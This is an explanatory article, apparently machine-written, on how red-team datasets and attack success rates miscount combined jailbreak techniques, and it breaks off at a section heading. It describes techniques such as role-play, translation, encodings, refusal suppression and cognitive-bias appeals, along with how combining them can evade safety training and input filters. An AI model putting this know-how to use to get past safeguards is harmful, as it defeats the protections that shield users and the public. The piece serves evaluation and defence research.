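# Combined attack techniques and single-label safety data: how red-team coverage is miscounted

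## Attack techniques, harm categories and attack success rates

A jailbreak is an input written to make an AI model comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. Developers train large language models to refuse such requests, and many also filter inputs and outputs. Attackers try to get past these safeguards by changing the form of a request while keeping its aim, for example by asking in a rare language or setting the request inside a story. Each reusable way of altering a request is a technique. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, notes that the attacker needs only the public prompt interface.

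Red-teaming is testing a model by attacking it on purpose, to find failures before others do. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice from military war games, in which a red team had to think like the enemy, through cybersecurity to AI. Some testers attack by hand. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), 48 master's students in Rome each spent two hours attacking Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text, and produced 1,364 conversations. Others use one model to attack another. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on three Anthropic models, all starting from a list of 7,826 harmful requests.

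*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a jailbreak usually consists of several techniques. An attack that uses two or more techniques, at once or in sequence, is a combined attack. Combined attacks sometimes succeed more often than their techniques do separately. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested all 132 ordered pairs of twelve simple techniques against three models. Most pairs did no better than the techniques in them, but a small fraction did. Datasets that allow only one label per attack may hide this difference, which matters because combinations are common in practice. Most of the conversations that the students in Rome produced needed more than one technique label.

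### What one row holds

A red-team dataset is a table with one row per attempt. Each row normally holds the original request, the attack (the altered text that the tester actually sent), the model's response, and a verdict on whether the attempt succeeded. *OpenRT* (2026) and *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) both describe testing software that records these four fields, and *OpenRT* adds the conversation history and the computing cost. Storing the request separately from the attack lets a tester use the same request in many rows and compare techniques with the aim held constant.

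Besides these fields, there are two kinds of labels. Technique labels describe how an attack works, and harm labels describe the kind of harm the attacker requests or the model produces.

In a harmless example, a publisher runs a chatbot about a detective novel and forbids it to give away the ending or reproduce the text. A reader who wants the last chapter writes in Italian and asks the chatbot to play the detective delivering the closing speech, and the chatbot outputs the chapter. The row for this attack has two technique labels, translation and role-play, and two harm labels, spoiler and copyright. The techniques and harms vary independently. Writing in English would remove the translation label but leave both harms, while asking for a summary of the ending would remove the copyright label but leave both techniques.

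In real data, harm labels and attack-technique labels cannot replace each other. Franco crossed ten harm categories with several families of attack. Against Claude Opus 4.8, requests in the child-safety category succeeded in 18.6% of attempts under a tree search, in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the prompt along several branches and drops the weak ones. The same requests succeeded in 2.9% of attempts under a single persuasive rewrite. A table with only harm labels would show just the pooled rate of 10.8%, which describes neither attack.

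### The attack success rate

The usual summary of such a table is the attack success rate, or ASR. It depends on a judge, the person or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function that takes a request and a response and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. In its simplest form,

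ASR = (attempts that the judge counts as successes) / (all attempts).

The students in Rome succeeded in 185 of 1,364 conversations, an ASR of 13.6%. Many papers count requests where this formula counts attempts. In the version that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, set out, the tester may collect up to K responses to each of n requests, and a request counts as broken if any one of them passes judge J:

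ASR(J, K) = (number of requests with at least one passing response among K) / n.

The tester chooses the judge, the allowance K and the requests. Each choice can greatly change the attack success rate, even when the model stays the same.

A model can agree to a request and then fail to carry it out. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) gives the example of a model that accepted a request for bomb-making instructions and supplied a recipe for a sauce. Under the paper's written criterion, an attack succeeds only if the response is a harmful completion of the request, so this one failed. A judge that only looks for phrases of refusal would probably have counted it as a success.

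Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests and scored the results in several ways. Translating the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded in 96.0% of cases when the judge searched for refusal phrases, but in only 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answer was. This moved the attack from first place among the eight to last. Nguyen and colleagues also read one model's 50 final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. They did not validate the scoring model against independent human labels, so 2.7% may not be the true rate either, but their reading shows that 96.0% is far too high.

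Making the same judge stricter or looser can matter as much. Franco sent every apparent success to a panel of five models from different vendors. The attack success rate for Opus 4.8 is 10.39% if one vote is enough, 5.76% under Franco's headline rule, which requires four votes, and 1.37% if all five must agree. The threshold also changes how the models rank. Opus 4.8 does slightly worse than the newer Claude Fable 5.1 (9.91%) with one vote, but clearly better with four (against 8.19%).

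Chouldechova and colleagues put the effect of judging errors into an equation. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The expected measurement is then

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 responses and found 89.0% agreement. The judge missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of failed attempts as jailbreaks. With these error rates, it understates the success rates of strong attacks and overstates those of very weak ones. A true rate of 50% would be measured as about 39%, and a true rate of 1% as about 3%.

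Judges' error rates can also differ between attacks, which is a concern when measuring combined attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues note that attacks built on nonsense strings may draw more confused replies, and that judges tend to mistake some confused replies for successes. If combining techniques confuses a model more than using one does, a lenient judge's scores will show a gain from combining where there is none.

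### Requests and attempts

Some requests in "harmful" test sets are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks and found one about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests under political activities, they judged one a clear violation of the policy it was supposed to break, seven borderline and two not violations. This helps explain why models in that comparison answered between 31% and 52% of the requests with no attack applied. To avoid this problem, Timm and colleagues had outside experts review each of their 180 technical requests, then revised those that a harmless rewording could have made innocent.

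Even when every request in a test set is harmful, the mix of requests affects the overall ASR. Over the two attack families that Franco ran against all three models, Fable 5.1 has a higher overall ASR than Opus 4.8 (8.19% against 5.76%). On cybersecurity requests alone, Fable 5.1 has the lower ASR (1.17% against 9.24%). A test set made up mainly of cybersecurity requests would therefore reverse the ranking of these two models, even with the same attacks and judges. Franco's list has between 28 and 599 requests per subcategory, so the larger subcategories count for more in its overall rates.

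The number of attempts has the simplest mathematics. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. Published comparisons have ignored this effect. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The paper drew 392 responses per request for its own method and kept the best one, but drew only one response per request for the rival. With 392 attempts per request, an attack with a 1% chance per attempt would reach 98%.

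They then tested repetition without any attack, sending plain requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 50 times each at a setting that makes its replies highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response passed the judge. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, under a similar though not identical judge. Some of these passes are probably judging errors, since more responses give a judge more chances to be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues repeated plain requests 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting and got success rates of 100% using the search for refusal phrases and 50% using the scoring model.

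A tester who tries twenty combinations of techniques on each request, and counts a success if any of them works, has made twenty attempts per request. A fair comparison would also give a single technique twenty attempts per request.

One remedy is to hold everything except the attack constant. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks as software modules and ran them all on ten models, using the same set of requests and the same judge. This makes the attacks' success rates comparable, though a shared judge can still score some attacks more leniently than others.

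### What the labels are for

Developers and evaluators use labelled results to find gaps in a model's defences. Harm labels show which kinds of harmful request succeed. In Franco's data, requests to develop software exploits succeeded in 21.9% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and in none on Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, whereas requests about psychological manipulation succeeded in 45.6% on Fable 5.1. Technique labels help identify which methods of attack work. For each technique in their random sample of attacks, Timm and colleagues calculated the difference in success rate between attacks with it and attacks without it, which requires a complete list of the techniques in every attack. Testers also report such findings to developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that FAR.AI published, the head of a testing team describes finding, reporting and helping to fix attacks with OpenAI and Anthropic.

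Filters also use labels. Anthropic trains the classifiers around Claude Fable 5 to distinguish four categories of cybersecurity use, from prohibited to benign. These categories describe what the user is trying to do, so they are close to harm labels. Giarrusso and colleagues argue that harm labels give a filter little useful information when an attack spans several messages, because each message may look innocent and the harm only becomes explicit near the end. They asked GPT-5 to spot the jailbreak attempt in 91 conversations where an attack had succeeded. It detected 65.9% without help and 78.0% when its instructions included their list of techniques. The gain is encouraging, but every conversation in the test was an attack, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The test also doesn't measure how many innocent users GPT-5 would block when given the list.

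The remaining use is telling outsiders what a test covered. MLCommons sorts its AILuminate benchmarks into 12 hazard categories and, in *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, names purchasers, standards organisations and policymakers among the people they serve. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, which measures a model's safety with and without a standard set of attack techniques and reports the difference as a "Resilience Gap". Readers of such a report have to rely on its categories. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, who interviewed 22 people who build or use red-team datasets, stress that the choice of categories decides which harms anyone tests for. The same goes for techniques. If a coverage table lists role-play and translation only on separate lines, readers cannot tell whether anyone tested the two together.

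## How attack techniques are combined

Role-play and translation combine easily in one attack because they serve different functions. Role-play gives the model a pretext for answering, and translation changes the wording that a safeguard has to recognise. Timm and colleagues sort 67 techniques by function into four roles.

| Role | Job in the attack | Examples | Where it usually acts | Number of techniques |
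|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | Carries the harmful request; can run as an attack by itself | A story or unfinished document with the request inside it | User prompt | 23 |
| Augmentation | Supports the attack without carrying the request | A persona, a false claim of authority, invented earlier turns | System prompt, message history or user prompt | 21 |
| Transformation | Changes the form of the content | A text encoding, an image of the text | User prompt | 17 |
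| Follow-up | Asks for more once the model has responded | A fixed request for further detail | Later turns | 6 |

Timm and colleagues divide the model's input into five layers. The system prompt holds standing instructions, which the model gives more weight than a user's messages. The message history holds earlier turns, which an attacker may be able to invent. The user prompt is the message that normally contains the request. The tool layer holds descriptions of software tools and the results those tools return, which models sometimes treat as more authoritative than the user. Follow-up turns come after the model's first response.

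Some attackers cannot reach all of these layers. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early study of why safety training fails, assumes an attacker who uses the chat window and cannot edit the system prompt or the history. Timm and colleagues define all five layers but describe their tests as sending each attack in a single user message, with optional scripted follow-ups. Their results therefore mainly concern attacks that arrive through the user's own messages.

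The same technique can be a core strategy in one attack and an augmentation in another. In the detective-novel example, role-play is a core strategy because the closing speech that the reader asks for is the forbidden text. If the reader had told the chatbot to act as a librarian and then asked for the last chapter directly, the role-play would have been an augmentation. A dataset with one label for role-play would record both attacks identically. This ambiguity could affect many rows, since Giarrusso and colleagues found role-play to be the most frequent component of combined attacks in the Rome data, with 331 occurrences.

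Even a full list of the techniques in an attack does not determine its text. Timm and colleagues call a particular arrangement of techniques a composite. Once a tester also chooses details such as the data format that a technique uses, the composite becomes a variant that the tester can run and score. Each of the 21 augmentations can be on or off, so 23 core strategies give 23 × 2²¹, or about 48 million, combinations before any transformation or follow-up. After excluding invalid combinations and allowing at most one transformation, Timm and colleagues still count more than 100 million variants.

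### Sequence, side by side, and several turns

Techniques run in sequence when one works on the output of another. If p is the original request, M1 the first technique and M2 the second, the attack is

M2(M1(p)).

The innermost technique in the formula is applied first. Bugnot and colleagues abbreviate the formula as M1∘M2, with the first technique on the left, whereas the usual mathematical convention is M2∘M1, so it is easy to reverse a pair by mistake when copying results from their paper.

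The order in which techniques are applied can change the result. Suppose M1 translates English into Italian and M2 reverses the letters of each word. If p is "last chapter", M2(M1(p)) first gives "ultimo capitolo" and then "omitlu olotipac", which contains both changes. In the opposite order, the reversal gives "tsal retpahc", which has no English words to translate. The translator may return this text unchanged, so the translation is missing, or it may guess the original words and translate those, so the reversal is lost.

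With other pairs, order makes no difference. If M1 puts a sentence a before the request p and M2 puts a sentence b after it, both orders give a + p + b. Order does matter when one of the techniques is an encoding E. Adding a and then encoding gives E(a + p), so the model must decode the opening sentence as well as the request. Encoding first gives a + E(p), which leaves the opening sentence readable. Both attacks would receive the same two technique labels.

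*Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, 2024) sets rules for the order in which 20 reversible text transformations can be chained. Binary encoding, for instance, makes sense only after any changes to whole words, because it leaves no words to rearrange. Decoding also depends on the order, since a program recovering a text s from f3(f2(f1(s))) has to undo f3 first, then f2, then f1. If a dataset lists the three labels without their order, a reader decoding the stored attack has to guess among six possible orders.

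Techniques can also be used in parallel, each shaping a different part or aspect of one input. A message might contain a persona, a claim of authority and a demand for a certain format, with no technique applied to another's output. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a system that gives a language model several tactics at once and asks for a single rewritten request, so there is no sequence to record. The paper also reports an average of 6.26 tactics per message across 16,854 jailbreak messages from two public collections of chats. GPT-4 counted the tactics and could name new ones as it went, so the average depends on how finely it divided them. The average may also be too high for failed attempts, because the researchers kept only messages that had drawn a harmful response from a lightly safety-trained model. Still, it suggests that real users often combine techniques without special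 software.

An attack can also spread its techniques over several turns. The simplest version sends a fixed follow-up regardless of the model's answer. Timm and colleagues call this "static" and use "dynamic" only for methods that query the target repeatedly and change the attack based on the results. They leave dynamic methods out of their tests because searching against a live model requires far more resources, although such methods can be especially effective against well-defended models. *Paper2Skill* (2026), which describes a way to turn published jailbreaks into reusable tests, notes that some multi-stage methods work only if the software preserves the order of the stages and the conversation history. The test description must also state whether later messages adapt to the model's responses. Otherwise, another tester might replay a fixed script and wrongly conclude that the attack no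 longer works.

These arrangements can occur together. An attacker could translate a request, put it inside a story next to a false claim of authority, and ask for more detail in the next turn. A label for each technique would show which techniques the attack used, but not how they were combined.

### Why a combination could beat its parts

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work, and both suggest reasons to combine techniques. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attack can bring these aims into conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way.

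Wei and colleagues tested this idea with refusal suppression, a technique that forbids the usual wordings of a refusal. It succeeded on 25% of 32 harmful requests against GPT-4. When they reversed the rules to encourage those wordings, it succeeded on none. This suggests that adding a list of rules was not enough and that the content of the rules mattered.

The second explanation is mismatched generalization. A model learns from a huge range of text before safety training, which uses a much narrower range of examples. It may therefore understand a language or an encoding in which it has never learned to refuse, and so follow requests written that way.

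The detective-novel attack could exploit both weaknesses. Staying in character competes with the publisher's ban, and Italian may lie outside the examples that taught the chatbot to keep the ending secret. If the ban is just strong enough to outweigh staying in character in English, and the chatbot is just cautious enough to refuse a plain question in Italian, each technique could fail alone while the two together succeed.

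Wei and colleagues tested several combinations in 2023. The smallest combined two techniques that exploit competing objectives with an encoding, which exploits mismatched generalization. Against GPT-4, the three techniques succeeded on 22%, 25% and 34% of the 32 requests when used separately, and on 56% when combined. Against Anthropic's Claude v1.3, the separate rates were 0%, 16% and 38%, and the combined rate was 66%.

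Both combinations clearly beat their best single part, but an attacker could also have tried the three techniques one after another. If the techniques succeeded independently, at least one would have worked on about 61% of requests for GPT-4 and a little under half for Claude. Compared with those figures, combining the techniques shows a gain on Claude and none on GPT-4. The techniques probably tend to succeed on the same easier requests, which would lower both figures and make combining them look better. With only 32 requests, small differences are weak evidence.

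Adding more techniques kept raising the success rate on GPT-4, but only up to a point on Claude. The middle-sized combination succeeded on 69% of requests on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude, while the largest succeeded on 94% and 81%. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern on 317 other requests that they had not used to design the attacks.

A single technique label can also hide the gain from combining attacks. On GPT-4, encoding only the request succeeded in 9% of cases and asking only for an encoded reply succeeded in 6%, while doing both succeeded in 34%. Most schemes would label all three attacks "encoding".

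These results are consistent with the two explanations but do not prove them. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect, since they could not inspect the models or their training data. Their combinations also added several things at once, so a gain may have come from exploiting one weakness harder rather than from exploiting both. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two explanations a "prominent hypothesis" and said the specific reasons for such failures were not sufficiently understood.

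### Why a combination could do worse

One technique can erase another when the two are combined. If an attacker disguises a request with odd characters and then has a language model paraphrase it, the paraphrase will probably use ordinary spelling. Bugnot and colleagues call a combined prompt complete when both techniques are still recognisable in the final text, and they found that many pairs often failed this condition. An incomplete prompt is a problem for the dataset as well as the attacker, because the tester's software may record both techniques when the model received only one. A low success rate for such a pair is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles the combination.

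The model may also be unable to read a combined prompt. Wei and colleagues' combinations did not work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model than GPT-4. When they sent it encoded requests, it neither refused nor gave a relevant answer in 91% of cases. It also failed on a harmless request in the same form, which suggests a lack of ability rather than better safety training. Timm and colleagues allow only one transformation per attack because chained transformations tend to produce prompts that models cannot parse.

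A combination that fails because the model cannot understand the encoded request may work on a later model. GPT-4 could follow encoded instructions that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, which made it vulnerable to attacks that had failed on the weaker model. Wei and colleagues expected the same to happen with other encodings as models improved. When a combination fails, testers should therefore check whether the model understands a harmless request in the same form. If it does not, the combination is worth testing again on the next model.

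Hard-to-read input can help the attacker when a separate filter guards the model. Wei and colleagues point out that a filter unable to decode a message cannot flag it, even if the model can read it easily. The best combination for an attacker would then be too complicated for the filter to decode but simple enough for the model to understand.

Adding a technique can make an attack easier to recognise. Claude v1.3 refused every request that Wei and colleagues placed inside well-known role-play prompts, including a harmless one. The model had apparently learned to reject these prompts whatever they contained. A technique that worked on Claude would probably have failed if combined with one of them, although Wei and colleagues do not report testing this. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) suggests a more general defence of flagging unusually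 complex inputs, since combining techniques makes an input more complex. Such a filter would also stop some innocent users, because long documents and detailed instructions are complex too.

### Early work on combined attacks

Wei and colleagues concluded in 2023 that combinations of simple attacks might be the hardest to defend against, because there are so many of them. Several projects in 2024 automated the process of combining attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* combined tactics from real users' chats to find more varied attacks and to produce safety training data. *h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a small programming language in which each attack is a composition of reusable techniques, and had software search for compositions that worked.

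Across 10,460 attacks from that search, success generally rose with the number of techniques. This was not a controlled comparison. The software kept attacks that scored above average and used them as examples for new ones, so attacks with more techniques may have done well because they were based on successful ones. It also scored each attack on only five requests during the search.

Huang's results, by contrast, suggest that an average composition was about as effective as an average single transformation, since trying 25 random compositions per request gave success rates similar to trying 20 single transformations. Most of the attack's strength came from repeated attempts, and success rates were low when Huang allowed only one composition per request. Bugnot and colleagues note that earlier systems mainly used combination to find more successful attacks, without analysing how the combined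 techniques affected one another.

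## Controlled tests of whether combinations beat their parts

To show that a combination beats its parts, a researcher needs to estimate how well the parts could have done separately. Suppose technique A alone succeeds on a share a of requests, technique B alone on a share b, and a message that uses both on a share c. Researchers can compare c with at least three baselines, and a pair may beat one but fall short of another.

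### Three baselines for a pair

The simplest baseline is the success rate of the stronger technique alone, max(a, b). If the combination's rate, c, is no higher, an attacker who already uses the stronger technique gains nothing by adding the weaker one.

A stricter baseline, like the one applied earlier to Wei and colleagues' results, is to try the two techniques in turn. If they succeed independently, this works on a share

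1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

of requests. Two rates that Bugnot and colleagues measured against DeepSeek's chat model illustrate the difference. Gaslighting, which feeds the model false claims, succeeded on 16.3% of requests, and cognitive hacking, which argues from logical fallacies, succeeded on 14.4%. The better part gives a baseline of 16.3%, while trying both in turn should succeed on 1 − 0.837 × 0.856, or about 28.4%. A pair that succeeded on 20% of requests would beat the better part but do worse than trying both in turn.

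Trying the two techniques separately takes two messages, while the pair takes one. This makes the comparison unfair to the pair as a measure of efficiency, since two independent attempts with the pair would reach 36%. The comparison makes more sense for coverage, because a tester who has run both techniques separately already knows which requests either one breaks and wants to know what else the pair would reveal.

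The formula also assumes that the two techniques succeed independently, which is often wrong. If gaslighting had broken every request that cognitive hacking broke, trying each separately would succeed on only 16.3% of requests. With no overlap, it would succeed on 30.7%. Testers who keep the result for each request can count the overlap directly. The same records may show gains that don't appear in the overall rates, because a combination that succeeds on 20% of requests could in principle break only requests that neither technique breaks alone.

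The third baseline comes from a statistical model of the odds of success, p/(1 − p). Simply adding two percentage effects can predict a rate above 100%, and working with the logarithm of the odds avoids this. The model is

log-odds(p) = β₀ + β_A·x_A + β_B·x_B + β_AB·x_A·x_B,

where x_A is 1 if the message uses technique A and 0 if it does not, and likewise for x_B. The last coefficient, β_AB, is the interaction, the part of the pair's effect that the separate effects do not predict. If it is zero, the odds of success for the pair are

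odds(a) × odds(b) / odds(p₀),

where p₀ is the success rate of plain requests with neither technique.

The prediction depends heavily on p₀. For the two DeepSeek rates, it is 76% if plain requests succeed 1% of the time, 38% if they succeed 5%, and 16% if they succeed 15%. A pair that succeeds 20% of the time would beat its better part in all three cases, but its interaction would be negative in the first two and positive in the third. Bugnot and colleagues list a separate rate for each of their twelve techniques but none for plain requests, so their table is not enough to calculate the prediction.

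### Full factorial designs

Estimating an interaction takes results from four conditions: neither technique, A alone, B alone, and both. This is the smallest full factorial design, an experiment that runs every combination of every factor's values. Medical researchers have long used such designs to test two treatments in one trial. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of that literature, defines the separate effects of a treatment as its effect without the other treatment and its effect with it. For technique B, these are b − p₀ and c − a. The interaction, in percentage points, is the difference between them:

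(c − a) − (b − p₀).

The main effect of technique B is the average of its effect without technique A and its effect with A. If B raises the success rate by 30 points when A is absent and lowers it by 30 points when A is present, its main effect is zero, and a report that gives only main effects would make B look harmless.

A study can run a full factorial design without estimating every interaction. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026), which studies how manipulative prompts affect accuracy and compliance, fits a log-odds model with one system-level factor and four prompt factors. The model estimates how the system-level factor changes the effect of each prompt factor, but not how the prompt factors change one another's effects. The paper adjusts its margins of error because the same question appears under many prompts. Red-team data need the same adjustment,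 because a hard request tends to fail in every condition.

A full factorial design needs 2^k conditions for k techniques that can each be on or off. Twelve techniques give 4,096 conditions, and running 520 requests through each would take more than two million responses per model, even if order made no difference. Covering arrays, a design from software engineering, include every pair of techniques in far fewer tests. Bugnot and colleagues limited the number of conditions by testing each technique alone and then in ordered pairs.

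### Twelve techniques in every ordered pair

Bugnot and colleagues took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and had a language model rewrite them with each technique. They sent the rewritten requests to DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. These models were already old when the study appeared in May 2026, but the researchers chose them because they refuse most direct requests without blocking every weak attack, which leaves room to measure a change in either direction. An attempt counted as a success if one classifier labeled the response unsafe and another labeled it as meeting the aim of the original request.

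| Technique | How it alters the request | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional framing | Puts it inside a story | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| Gaslighting | Adds false claims | 16.3% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Cognitive hacking | Adds fallacious arguments | 14.4% | 12.2% | 13.9% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special access | 12.9% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Role-play | Gives the model a persona | 8.3% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
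| N-shot hacking | Adds examples of compliance | 7.7% | 19.2% | 2.8% |
| Forced completion | Turns it into an unfinished text | 6.7% | 15.5% | 1.7% |
| Translation | Changes the language | 6.2% | 24.4% | 4.4% |
| Encryption | Encodes the text | 4.0% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords it | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Obfuscation | Inserts odd characters | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt injection | Tells the model to ignore earlier instructions | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
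| Average | | 11.9% | 14.8% | 7.0% |

Fictional framing accounts for much of these averages. Without it, they fall to 7.3%, 9.8% and 3.4%.

For the pairs, the rewriting model applied two techniques in sequence. With 132 ordered pairs, this makes 68,640 chains per model. Each pair had to pass two tests. The completeness test kept only complete prompts, as judged by a set of classifiers. Bugnot and colleagues then dropped every pair whose number of complete prompts fell below the median for that model, which for DeepSeek was 134 out of 520. The validity test required the remaining pairs to beat both of their parts:

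ASR(pair, complete prompts only) > max(ASR(A), ASR(B)).

Depending on the model, 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) passed both tests. These percentages count the dropped pairs as failures, although nobody compared their success rates with those of their parts. About half of the pairs remained, and roughly 10% to 28% of those showed a gain.

Bugnot and colleagues report that no pair of techniques produced gains on all three models. For instance, adding n-shot hacking after gaslighting, cognitive hacking or translation produced gains on DeepSeek and GPT-3.5, but not on GPT-4. A tester who finds a strong pair on one model therefore has little reason to expect it to work on another.

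Many pairs failed because rewriting the prompts removed one of the techniques. Most chains that began with obfuscation produced no prompts with both techniques, whereas chains with gaslighting kept both in about 420 of 520 prompts. Other pairs often kept both techniques and still failed. Pairs that combined prompt injection with obfuscation, translation, encryption or paraphrasing averaged 338 prompts with both techniques but a success rate of only 0.76%.

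### Selected prompts and chance gains

The validity test compares success rates on different sets of requests. Bugnot and colleagues calculated a pair's rate only on its complete prompts, but calculated each technique's separate rate on all 520 requests. This could easily make a loss look like a gain. For example, gaslighting's 16.3% on DeepSeek is about 85 successful requests. If a pair had 134 complete prompts and 40 of those 85 requests were among them, gaslighting's rate on the pair's own requests would be 30%. A pair with a 20% success rate would then do worse than gaslighting alone but still pass the test.

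The error could also go the other way if the complete prompts came from harder requests. Recalculating the separate rates on each pair's own subset would solve the problem without new model responses.

However, the filter probably favours pairs overall, because a pair's rate leaves out every prompt in which a technique disappeared, while the separate rates include all rewrites, even those that applied the technique badly. The filter also makes mistakes. Its technique classifiers agreed with human labels 91.67% of the time on 266 combined prompts. If their errors are independent, both verdicts on a pair are right for only about 84% of prompts.

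Pairs can also pass the validity test by chance, because any excess over the better part counts as a gain, however small. With 134 prompts and a true success rate of 16.3%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. If the roughly 66 remaining pairs were all exactly as good as their better part, about half would pass by luck. Only 7 to 18 passed, so many pairs must be worse than their better part. The negative result is therefore fairly secure, but any single gain could be due to chance. Chance may also explain some of the disagreement between models, since a pair with a small real gain could pass on one model and narrowly fail on another.

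Even fewer pairs would show a gain against the stricter baseline of trying both techniques in turn. That baseline always succeeds at least as often as the better technique alone, so no pair that failed the validity test could beat it.

On the other hand, the design probably understates what a capable attacker could do. The software applied two techniques in a fixed order, without checking the model's responses or trying another pair after a failure, so Bugnot and colleagues call the result a lower bound on the threat. The combinations that worked best for Wei and colleagues in 2023 used more than two techniques, and a person combining two techniques in a single message would be less likely to erase one of them. The 5% to 14% figures therefore describe automatic two-step chains on three older models. Timm and colleagues tested combined attacks on 2026 models at a much larger scale.

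### Conflicting statements about fictional framing

Fictional framing is by far the strongest of the twelve techniques, so pairs that contain it have the highest baseline to beat. Bugnot and colleagues report that adding fictional framing after a weaker technique works better than the weaker technique alone but consistently worse than fictional framing alone. The chains generally do worse still when fictional framing comes first.

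Their table of chains that begin with gaslighting seems to contradict this. It marks gaslighting followed by fictional framing as a gain on all three models, and its caption defines gains and losses "relative to individual baselines". If a gain means doing better than either technique alone, this pair beats fictional framing alone and also contradicts the finding that no pair gains on every model.

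The most likely explanation is that the marks in this table compare each chain with gaslighting only. For example, a chain at 40% on DeepSeek would be far above gaslighting's 16.3% but far below fictional framing's 63.1%. If so, the text and the table agree, and the table shows that on GPT-4, ten of the eleven techniques made gaslighting less effective when added after it.

The paper's closing discussion does not fit this explanation. It lists fictional framing among the techniques in chains that "consistently showed synergistic gains", and its example is fictional framing followed by gaslighting, an order that generally harms the attack according to the results section. The results section is more reliable because it compares the chains with both baselines. Fictional framing mostly just works well by itself, but someone who read only the discussion would probably conclude that it combines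 well with other techniques.

### Reinforcing and opposing cognitive biases

Persuasive appeals may be easier to combine than encodings or translations, because one message can contain several appeals without one erasing another. In *Exploiting Synergistic Cognitive Biases to Bypass Safety in LLMs*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied appeals to cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in human judgement, such as trusting a claim because of who makes it (authority bias). Their system, CognitiveAttack, rewrites a harmful request to appeal to one or more of 154 biases from the psychological literature.

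In a longer version with the same title, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report testing single biases on 50 requests against the model DeepSeek-V3. The most effective bias succeeded on 44% of requests, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, succeeded on 20%. The 44% figure is probably too high because it is the best of 154 results from small samples, and the top result in such a list tends to be partly due to luck.

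Yang and colleagues then tested selected pairs of biases and plotted how much each pair gained or lost compared with single biases. Some pairs did better than their parts and others did worse, which they attribute to conflict or redundancy between the biases. This agrees with Bugnot and colleagues that combining can help or hurt. However, the comparison does not estimate an interaction on the log-odds scale, and it used the same small set of 50 requests. Two success rates near 30% from samples of that size can easily differ by 10 points by chance.

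The study's headline result instead compares CognitiveAttack with an earlier method based on persuasion. Across 30 models, CognitiveAttack averaged a 60.1% success rate on HarmBench, another public test set, against 31.6% for the earlier method. Yang and colleagues present this as evidence that combining biases is powerful. But CognitiveAttack is also a language model that they trained to write successful attacks, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers from a target model. The 28.5-point difference therefore mixes the effect of combining biases with the effect of training.

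Training seems to matter a great deal. In the longer version, Yang and colleagues compare three ways of producing the attacks, tested against four models. Prompting an ordinary model to write them gave an average success rate of 24%, training on examples raised it to 39%, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 86%. Three of the four target models had also supplied the rewards during reinforcement learning, which would inflate the final figure, but the success rate against the fourth, DeepSeek-V3, also rose, to 94.9%. This comparison varies the training, so it doesn't show how much the number of biases contributes. To measure that, researchers would have to train a second attacker in the same way but limit it to one bias per message.

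Yang and colleagues also counted which biases appear together in successful attacks. Confirmation bias and authority bias were the most common pair among those they plotted, at 17.0%. Without the same count for failed attacks, this figure does not show that the pair is effective. If the pair also appeared in 17% of failed attacks, it would be no better than average. Most successful attacks contained between two and five biases, but this too may only reflect what the attacker learned to write.

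### A full grid with separate factor effects

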